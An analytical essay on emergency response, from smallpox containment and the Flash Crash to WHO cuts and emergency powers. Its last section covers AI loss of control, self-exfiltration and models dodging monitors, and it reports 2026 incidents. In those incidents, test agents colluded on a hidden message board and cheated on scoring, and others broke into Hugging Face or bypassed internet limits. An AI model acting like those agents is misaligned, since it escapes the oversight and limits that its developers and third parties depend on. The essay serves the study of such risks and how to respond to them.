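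This success cannot be attributed entirely to containment, because mass vaccination continued at full speed, with 33 million doses in 1969 alone. Sierra Leone provides better evidence. It had Africa's highest reported smallpox rate in 1967, yet seven of its 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to start there. In West Java, Indonesia, one district used only containment, another combined it with mass vaccination, and a third began with mass vaccination. Lane reports that the results convinced Indonesian officials that containment was better, though three districts are a very small sample.

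India and Bangladesh then used the method on a much larger scale. India ended transmission in 1975, and the world's last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. According to the CDC, a WHO team confirmed that this case was the last by searching for further cases and containing any spread.

### Why smallpox did not require mass coverage

At any given time, most places had no smallpox. Even in a heavily infected Indian district, researchers found it in no more than 1% of villages at once. Teams that knew which villages were infected could skip the rest, whereas a mass vaccination campaign had to visit every village and return for the children born later.

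Teams could find the infected villages because almost anyone could recognise the rash. Official reports had captured only about 5% of cases in Nigeria, so the teams took photographs to markets and schools and asked whether people had seen anyone who looked like that. In India they paid for reports, and raised the reward from 25 to 100 rupees as cases became rare.

The contacts were also easy to find. The virus usually spread through long face-to-face contact, at a stage when patients were too ill to travel, so most people at risk were in the patient's household. Vaccination could still protect them up to about three days after exposure. Teams often vaccinated the rest of the village too, in case they had missed a contact or a vaccination had failed. No animal carried the virus, so it could not return from the wild once the last human chain of infection ended.

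Containment also depended on the cooperation of patients' families. Many in West Africa hid their sick because care in the smallpox hospitals was so poor that isolation there seemed like a death sentence. The campaign switched to isolating patients at home and vaccinating the relatives who nursed them.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2002 model of a smallpox attack favoured mass vaccination. Lane objects to its assumptions that patients would spread the virus before they had symptoms and that health workers would find only half of their contacts. Several later models with assumptions closer to the historical record favoured containment. Lane worked on the original campaign and is hardly neutral, but the field evidence supports him. Mass vaccination might well be the better choice for a disease that did behave as Kaplan and colleagues assumed.

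### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Smallpox spread slowly enough for Foege's teams to miss a case and still catch the next one. A leverage risk allows fewer mistakes, although blocking a single step may be enough to stop it.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Investigators traced this "Flash Crash" to one firm's attempt to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010).

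The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators. The timeline below draws on extracts and summaries of that report in *The Flash Crash*, Drum (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The firm's program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts as prices fell rapidly |
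| 2:45:28 | Buy orders were below 1% of their level that morning, and an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and prices stabilised and then rose |
| 2:51 | The program stopped selling |

The five-second pause seems to have contained the fall without removing its source, since the program kept selling for more than five minutes as the market rose. The pause gave other traders, many of them using computers, time to place new buy orders.

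We can't rule out from a single event that prices would have turned at that moment anyway. The pause covered only the futures, and a second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares at about 2:45. A few of those shares briefly traded for a penny.

Stopping the order might have worked better than pausing trading. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a study of smaller flash crashes, which found that most were each due to a single large order, with no real cascade. An exchange that refused such an order, or made the seller spread it out, might never need to pause trading.

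### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

Circuit breakers, which halt or slow trading after a sharp fall, can push selling onto other exchanges. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange briefly stopped trading while other exchanges kept trading. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) reports that orders moved to those exchanges and added greatly to the pressure on them. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares that apply to every American exchange at once.

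Circuit breakers may also hasten selling, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect in a 1994 model, and China may have experienced it in January 2016. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two. The authorities abandoned the rules after four trading days.

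On four days in March 2020, American shares fell 7%, triggering a 15-minute trading halt, but they never reached the next threshold, at 13%. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though exchanges were helping to judge their own system. The gap between the thresholds may explain the difference from China. Chinese traders returned from the first halt knowing that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, whereas the next American threshold was six points away.

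Whether a pause helps also depends on why prices are falling. It helps if buyers are absent only briefly, but it cannot undo bad news. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, official advisers accept that the five-second pause worked in 2010 but warn that it could be too short if major news were driving the market.

### What has to be ready beforehand

The E-mini pause took effect at once because the exchange had programmed it in advance. People react more slowly, but they also depend on earlier preparation. A response can start only when its slowest essential part is ready. Suppose that trained staff can leave tomorrow and vaccine can arrive in three days, but nobody can release the money for three weeks. By then an outbreak that doubles every week will have grown eightfold, and delivering the vaccine faster would not have helped.

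The African smallpox campaign trained its staff on schedule, by September 1966, but supplies arrived late and some governments did not sign agreements until March 1967. Two refused to sign until WHO formally promised to pay for fuel and travel. Foege could start in December 1966 because he borrowed vehicles and used a radio network that missionaries kept for medical emergencies.

Problems with legal authority and cash arose even after work had begun. Police in Enugu, the regional capital, arrested Foege for carrying maps while he was looking for places to vaccinate people, and held him until a health ministry colleague got him out. In India, according to the CDC's David Sencer, he sometimes carried millions of rupees in a briefcase so that workers would get their wages.

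Responders also need practice. The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service trains doctors and scientists to investigate outbreaks. Its founder, Alexander Langmuir, designed it in the early Cold War as a defence against biological attack, but its officers learn by investigating ordinary outbreaks. In his first month as an officer, Foege worked on malaria, typhoid and hepatitis.

In March 1963 a paediatrician in Farmington, New Mexico, reported a baby with a rash that might be smallpox. Foege, who was 27 and had never seen a case, read a textbook on the flight and reached the hospital that evening. Local health departments supplied staff and vehicles, and within days the team had found and vaccinated every possible contact. The first laboratory results were compatible with smallpox, but on the third day, after the false alarm had tested nearly every part of the response, a corrected report identified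 herpes.

### The ALERT reservists

In 2022 *Case for emergency response teams*, which Gavin Leech co-wrote, proposed a reserve force for global emergencies called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. (Longtermists give great weight to how today's actions affect the distant future.) The idea came from Epidemic Forecasting, a research group set up in a hurry to advise governments on Covid-19. The group was often short of project managers, and its founders thought it would have done much better if its members had trained together before the pandemic.

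ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists with ordinary jobs, since the most useful people are unlikely to wait idle for a disaster. Each would be at least 90% likely to be available at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would keep its legal registration, some ready money and a list of managers on call. Someone would watch for a clearly specified trigger, and the team would hold a one- or two-week exercise every year.

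If 40 reservists each have a 90% chance of being free, 36 should turn up on average. But the same emergency could keep many of them away at once. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals would need the doctors and governments would need the epidemiologists.

Within months ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it soon faded. According to *ALERT*, Nuño Sempere's fundraising page on Manifund, several people took up the idea in turn and each gave up as their circumstances changed. Sempere revived it as Sentinel, whose response arm later shrank for lack of money. Even before it shrank, he was more confident that his team could foresee an invasion of Taiwan than that it could do anything about one.

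Sentinel's forecasters did better than its responders, which suggests that regular work helps, although one failed project may only show that it lacked money or the right leader. The forecasters assessed news every week, so they practised constantly and donors could see the results. The responders had little to do between emergencies, and ALERT planned to practise once a year. The Epidemic Intelligence Service investigates outbreaks that would need investigating anyway, which gives it regular practice and a steady reason for funding.

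A new reserve team will probably last longer if it does similar work between major emergencies, such as helping with regional outbreaks or floods. That work must be easy to drop, or the team will be busy when a larger emergency comes. The team also needs at least one paid person to keep it going, because reservists with other careers will gradually stop taking part.

### When to lift containment

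If officials lift containment while the source remains, the problem can grow back. Suppose strict measures hold R at 0.5, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases shrinks to about eight after seven rounds of infection. If officials then lift all the measures and R returns to 2, cases will climb back to about 1,000 after seven more rounds. Under the simplest assumptions about chance extinction, the probability that all eight chains of infection die out on their own is only 0.4%. Three more rounds of restrictions would leave about one case and raise that probability to about 50%, which is still too low to justify lifting them.

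Officials also have to know how many cases remain. A period without reported cases is weak evidence that a disease is gone unless people have been searching for it. After September 1969, western and central Africa reported no smallpox for six months, but searchers then found that it had been spreading in northern Nigeria the whole time. If officials hear of only 5% of cases, they have a 36% chance of hearing about none of the next 20, compared with about one in a million if active searches find half of all cases.

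For Ebola, WHO waits 42 days after the last possible exposure to a confirmed patient before declaring an outbreak over, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. A shorter wait risks giving the all-clear too early, as Britain did with foot-and-mouth in 2007. Where waiting is burdensome, officials can lift one measure at a time, pause long enough to see the effect, and set a threshold for reinstating the measure.

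The African campaign vaccinated people against both measles and smallpox, and the different results show how much depends on removing the source. In crowded cities, measles cases fell by about half for a year after each mass campaign. In more sparsely populated areas, the improvement lasted two years. Cases then returned to their earlier level because the virus was still circulating and children were still being born without protection. After American funding ended in 1972, smallpox immunity and the quality of surveillance declined across the region, but smallpox did not return.

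## Keeping the means of response under control

The decline in African smallpox surveillance did no harm because the virus was gone. Most dangers can return, so the means of stopping them must keep working between emergencies, and the people who use those means must stay accountable to everyone else.

*Control of response processes* is the continued ability of accountable people to learn what is happening, communicate, and make, carry out and reverse decisions. People are accountable if others can find out what they did, question them about it and remove them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it, and that one group can be in control while another is not. For example, a minister may control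 an emergency response that parliament can no longer influence.

People can't tell what is happening when their instruments fail, lag behind events or measure the wrong thing. Early in 2020 Britain tested so few people for Covid-19 that ministers did not realise how far the virus had spread. Communication fails when a channel breaks or a message is unclear. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that confusion between official advice and binding law made some rules practically impossible for the police to enforce.

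Decisions fail through deadlock, or because nobody will revise an old plan. In October 2020 Northern Ireland's divided government chose four weeks of restrictions, although its advisers had called for six. Responders fail to carry out decisions when they lack staff, tools or legal authority, or when they act too late. Reversing a response is the easiest function to overlook. It fails when nobody has planned how to stop, or when the alternatives have disappeared. When the UK's four governments entered the first lockdown, none of them had a strategy for leaving it.

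### When a problem disables its own remedy

On 4 October 2021, Facebook ran a command during maintenance to check the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing program should have blocked it but had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

A second failure followed at Facebook's smaller sites, which run DNS servers that translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Facebook had programmed these servers to stop advertising their location if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally means a fault in the local connection. This time they all lost contact at once and stopped advertising their location, so the rest of the internet could not reach them even though they were still running.

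The outage also took away the engineers' means of repairing it. They could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the *out-of-band* network, a separate route for reaching machines when the main one fails, was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed both their entry and their access to the machines. From outside, facebook.com was unreachable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, according to Martinho and Strickx in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

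A back-up channel is useful only if it works when the main one fails. If two channels each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both fail on about one day in 900. Improving the back-up's own equipment would then make little difference, because nearly all the double failures come from the shared cause.

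An independent channel therefore needs its own power, network, address list and login system, and staff who know how to use it. A satellite phone with a printed list of numbers would be enough for many purposes. The missionaries' radio network that Foege borrowed in Nigeria had similar advantages. A health team that coordinated over WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, would have lost contact during the outage even if its own equipment was working.

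The surest way to find a shared cause of failure is to switch off the main system deliberately. Facebook had long run "storm" drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped its engineers restore services gradually, since power use suddenly rising by tens of megawatts could have caused new failures. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

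*What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Fred Cohen, a security consultant who called the company negligent for letting a single act have such large consequences. Facebook responded to a different criticism, that its security had slowed the repair. It argued that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That trade-off is reasonable for a social network, but not for a hospital or a missile warning system, which cannot wait six hours to recover.

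One emergency can also disable the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. An attack on another airport had diverted so many planes there that aircraft had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Officials handling an emergency should keep a list of the safeguards they have suspended to deal with it.

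### Capacity that decays between emergencies

In January 2025 the United States gave WHO a year's notice of its withdrawal. It had supplied roughly 18% of WHO's funding, according to Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025), and other donors were cutting back too. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Devex and The Independent (Uganda) (2025) reported the provisional staff figures that WHO gave member states in November 2025.

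| Measure | WHO's figure |
|---|---|
| Staff in January 2025 | 9,401 |
| Projected staff in June 2026 | 7,030 |
| Dismissals | 1,282 |
| Retirements and other departures | 1,089 |
| Reduction at the Geneva headquarters | 808 |
| Reduction at the Africa regional office | 774 |

WHO's staff was projected to fall by 25%. A later paper for its executive board projected a fall of 22%, to about 7,300 people, according to the Kazakh outlet BAQ.KZ. The American notice of withdrawal expired in January 2026. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it paid what it owed, but it still owed about $260 million in dues, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026).

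Before the cuts, WHO had added about 728 posts between 2014 and 2017 and another 1,429 under its current head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, according to Health Policy Watch. The cuts took it back to roughly its size in 2014, when it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, though partly for political reasons. Staff numbers are a crude measure of the ability to respond, because some of the lost posts may have mattered little and the figures do not fully count consultants and temporary staff, many of whom may also have gone.

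Think Global Health reported in May 2026 that WHO now plans to leave operational work in emergencies to countries and partners that can lead it, and to step in where nobody else can. This could work well in a country with a strong health ministry, but it is riskier where donors have cut their support for the ministry as well as for WHO. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo came during these cuts, but war and late detection make it a poor test of their effect.

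Losing a few staff can do disproportionate damage to an agency's ability to respond. Suppose a response needs five different specialists, each independently available 90% of the time. An agency that employs one of each can send a full team only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while an agency with two of each can send one 95% of the time. Dismissing the second set of specialists, who look idle on most days, halves the wage bill but raises the chance that the agency can't send a full team from 5% to 41%.

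This loss goes unnoticed between emergencies unless someone checks for it. An agency could call out a team without warning twice a year and publish how long it took to assemble. Steadier funding would also help. Tedros wants membership fees to eventually cover half of WHO's budget, so that the agency depends less on a handful of donors. That would protect it from sudden cuts in voluntary contributions, but not from members failing to pay their fees, as the United States did.

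### Gradual disempowerment

A society can keep its responders funded and its back-up channels working and still lose control if it comes to depend on systems it can no longer direct. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could cause this without a sudden leap in its abilities or any AI trying to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

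If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that insists on them may fall behind its military rivals.

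Trouble in one area can then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against restrictions. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They might end up rich but with little say over what happens or, worse, unable to secure food or land. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

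Dependence of this kind can make an emergency power useless even though it remains legally intact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps both the authority and the physical access to switch a system off, but has no workable alternative to it. For example, if a city lets AI dispatch its ambulances, human dispatchers might be able to take over within minutes in the first year. Ten years later, they might have retired without being replaced, and people would die if the system were switched off for a day. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that switching AI off will keep becoming more disruptive in this way across whole economies.

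The main objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is that people would still own the companies and the machines. The profits would go to the owners, so the likely result is extreme inequality of power among people, unless the AI systems pursue aims their owners reject. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reason to cooperate to avoid losing control themselves.

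Formal ownership does not always bring control, however. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the example also suggests that people notice when rulers lose power, since English kings lost theirs over centuries that included a civil war, an execution and a forced change of monarch.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related criticism of the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects protest, political conflict and changes of course. This is plausible, but the opposition would have to come while people still had leverage, because a strike does nothing if the employer no longer needs the workers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches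 a similar conclusion about law from a formal model, in which protective institutions last only if the losses they impose on an AI stay large relative to what it can produce.

Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, asks whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But this comparison is a poor guide to a future in which people can no longer secure necessities, because the aristocrats lost influence to other people, who had similar needs, and most kept enough wealth to live on.

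Slow problems usually offer many chances to intervene, but gradual disempowerment may reduce societies' ability to respond as it grows. It could therefore become too late to intervene before much visible harm has occurred, and the milder form of disempowerment might even look like an economic boom. This answers the most important objection for early response, which is that societies can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help.

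Monitoring for this loss of control would be cheap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of national income that AI generates, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of new laws. So far there is little evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who apparently followed AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions that depended on their values. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower users also became more common over time, though the researchers could not establish why. These findings concern individuals and reveal little about whether governments or companies are losing control.

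Organisations can also stay able to work without a system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The city with the AI dispatcher could run one shift a month by hand. Ambulances might arrive a little later on those shifts, but the human dispatchers would keep their skills and the city would learn how a longer shutdown would affect the service.

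Limits on AI itself are harder to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit lost by following it, and that countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not. They therefore regard most such limits as stopgaps.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A response system can also become too powerful for anyone to restrain. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom gave a reason the world might still need a very powerful one. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently from today.

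Bostrom calls today's arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses a thought experiment in which physicists discover an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Nobody knew beforehand that making them would be hard. He calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne bomb would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity, so energy is not what makes such weapons expensive. A large part of the difficulty is the need for scarce materials such as plutonium, but a future weapon might not need anything scarce.

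An example shows why Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose ten million people could build a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and one in a million of them tries each year. That makes ten attempts a year, or 1,000 in a century. If the police stop 99% of them, ten succeed. To keep the chance of even one success in a century below 10%, the police would have to stop about 99.99%.

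Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world would need preventive policing effective enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to stop states from racing to build weapons of mass destruction or refusing to join agreements against them. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that lets officials monitor them. He does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable, and Nielsen regards the question as open. Nielsen thinks such measures are worth considering only if a catastrophic technology is both very likely and close.

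Error is a serious problem for this plan. If a system monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000 innocent people to find ten attackers. That might be tolerable if a flag led to a discreet check by someone with a warrant, but monstrous if it led to prison. A global authority could also be wrong about which technologies are dangerous, and no country would be free to try a different policy and reveal the mistake.

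Tyranny is the larger worry, and Nielsen points to the secret police of East Germany and the Soviet Union. A system that can stop anyone from preparing an attack can also stop anyone from organising an opposition party, so whoever captured it might never lose power. Such a system would turn a danger that could come from many places into one that comes from a single place. This is a leverage risk, a term also used for nuclear launch orders.

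Nielsen still thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as today. He observes that companies such as Apple know far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seem to have done relatively little harm with it. This comparison is weak reassurance, because Apple has competitors and has to obey courts, and a global monitoring system might have neither constraint. He argues more convincingly that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, so there may be many untried ways to improve on them.

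Both men also favour developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, which might reduce the need for such policing. Much early detection is already far less intrusive. Sewage sequencing can find a virus in a city without identifying anyone who has it, and searching for asteroids requires no information about people.

### How governments use emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions include emergency provisions, which typically let governments act faster or restrict rights for a time. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined the effects of these provisions in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) by comparing how countries coped with natural disasters. In disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more extra power. Basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare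 an emergency.

Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the finding on deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on saving lives. Their comparison cannot prove this, because countries with strong emergency powers may also have weaker public services or a history of unrest. But it does not support the idea that a stronger executive protects people better.

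Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if the usual risk were 4% a year, it would rise to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. Some of the association may also arise because leaders who already plan to weaken democracy have a reason to declare an emergency.

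### Safeguards and speed

Four safeguards can reduce these dangers. None of them has to slow the first response, though each can if governments design it badly.

| Safeguard | Where it costs speed | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | When the legislature cannot meet to renew a power that responders still need | At the start, because the power takes effect at once |
| Legislative review | When the law requires a vote before urgent action | When the vote comes soon afterwards, or ministers have planned the measure well ahead |
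| Divided authority | When several people must agree to the first step | When one person can begin and the others decide whether to continue |
| Reversible measures | When officials try them first although only a drastic step could work | When they contain the problem or allow time to investigate |

A time limit on emergency powers is weak if the people who hold the powers can renew them. American presidents can extend a national emergency every year, and the one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. In France, the government can declare a state of emergency alone for 12 days, after which parliament must approve any extension. This lets the government act immediately, but the need for parliament's approval did not prevent a long emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and a new law made several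 of the powers permanent before the emergency ended in 2017.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the required majority at each renewal, to 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so that a government with a narrow majority could not prolong an emergency without broader support. Such a safeguard has to cover every law that a government might use to respond to an emergency. South Africa's constitution already requires 60% after the first extension of a state of emergency, but in 2020 the government fought Covid-19 under a separate disaster law without that requirement, and ministers renewed the measures month by month until April 2022.

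Parliament was slow to review England's lockdown rules during the pandemic. The first lockdown regulations took legal effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. Delaying the regulations a week for a vote would have been dangerous, since cases would nearly have quadrupled in that time at the early growth rate that Arnold and colleagues estimated. But Parliament could have voted within days of the regulations taking effect.

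In July 2020, the UK government could have held a parliamentary vote on requiring shoppers to wear masks without delaying the rule. It announced the rule ten days before it took effect on 24 July, but published the regulations only on 23 July. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to legislatures on how governments use them.

Concentrating authority does not guarantee speed. In autumn 2020 a small group of ministers ran the response in Scotland and imposed local restrictions quickly. The UK government also often sidelined its Cabinet but acted late. In Wales, where the full Cabinet decided mostly by consensus, 18 days passed between the advice to tighten restrictions and the start of a two-week lockdown. Three governments are too few to establish how concentrating authority affects speed, but the Welsh delay shows that wide consultation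 needs a deadline.

A country could let a single health officer close a market for three days, but require a minister's agreement for a longer closure and the legislature's agreement for a national one. Requiring a second person's consent is worth some delay when a step can't be undone, such as launching nuclear missiles. Reversible measures need an exit plan that states the conditions for lifting them and who will decide. Officials can write this plan in the first week of an emergency, so it doesn't have to delay the start of the measures.

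South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 tested this safeguard. Troops entered the parliament building, but 190 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously against martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The rule would not have delayed the response to a real emergency, because the president could act before the Assembly voted.

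It worked partly because some soldiers held back. One commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out of the chamber. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated security forces could remove this discretion, so a country that adopted them would have to give its legislature another way to stop an unlawful order.

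## Early warning and emergency response for advanced AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. No publicly known event has met that definition. But in July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code.) OpenAI could still stop the agents, but took weeks to realise that it needed to.

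### How an AI emergency might grow

An AI emergency could cascade if agents copied themselves, or if each agent that broke the rules made it easier for others to do so. Gruetzemacher compares one version, in which AI systems trigger one another faster than people can follow, to a flash crash. A cascade offers chances to intervene, but people may be too slow to use them. If the number of agents doubled every hour, a problem that began after the staff went home could be a thousand times larger by morning. Automatic limits, such as a cap on how many copies can run without a person's approval, would help most.

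An emergency could also grow if one step gave a system far more power. A model might copy its own *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to computers outside its developer's control. Gruetzemacher calls the period just after this the *self-exfiltration window*. The system still depends on a few identifiable computers then, so cutting them off might end the problem. The window could be very short, which is a reason to put safeguards on the copying itself. For example, if the weights fill two terabytes and the data centre limits outgoing traffic to ten megabytes a second, copying them out takes more than two days.

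An AI model that causes an emergency might also conceal it because, unlike a virus, it can change its behaviour when somebody is watching. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each forbidden action, it will catch at least one of ten actions 89% of the time. But if the model breaks rules only where monitoring is weak, ten actions may be no easier to catch than one. The time for intervention could then pass before anyone sees a sign of trouble, and a long clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

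Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as a loss of control, though one that would take years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

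Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring included a check on how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

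The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
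| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared system, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the system, and agents set up a new message board and got back online |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
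| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. People at OpenAI had seen the behaviour by late May, so not all of this delay was a detection lag. The company began stopping the evaluations 22 days after the June alert.

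People failed to act on the early signs for different reasons. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the message board, which another team had seen in May. The staff who received the June alert traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but they underestimated the danger.

After the crash, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared system, which happened to erase the message board. It then restarted the evaluations without addressing the source of the damage, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July. If the company had stopped the evaluations until someone understood what the agents had been doing, it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

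Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Luck may also have helped, since many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine.

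By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this with tools it already had. It was using AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not run them on these evaluations, where it had also removed safeguards from the models.

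### OpenAI's pauses and the September escape

In August 2026 OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its safety rules. Under one new rule, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

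OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do better on this test than on a new incident.

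A new incident on 20 September was a fairer test. An agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet during a training run found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

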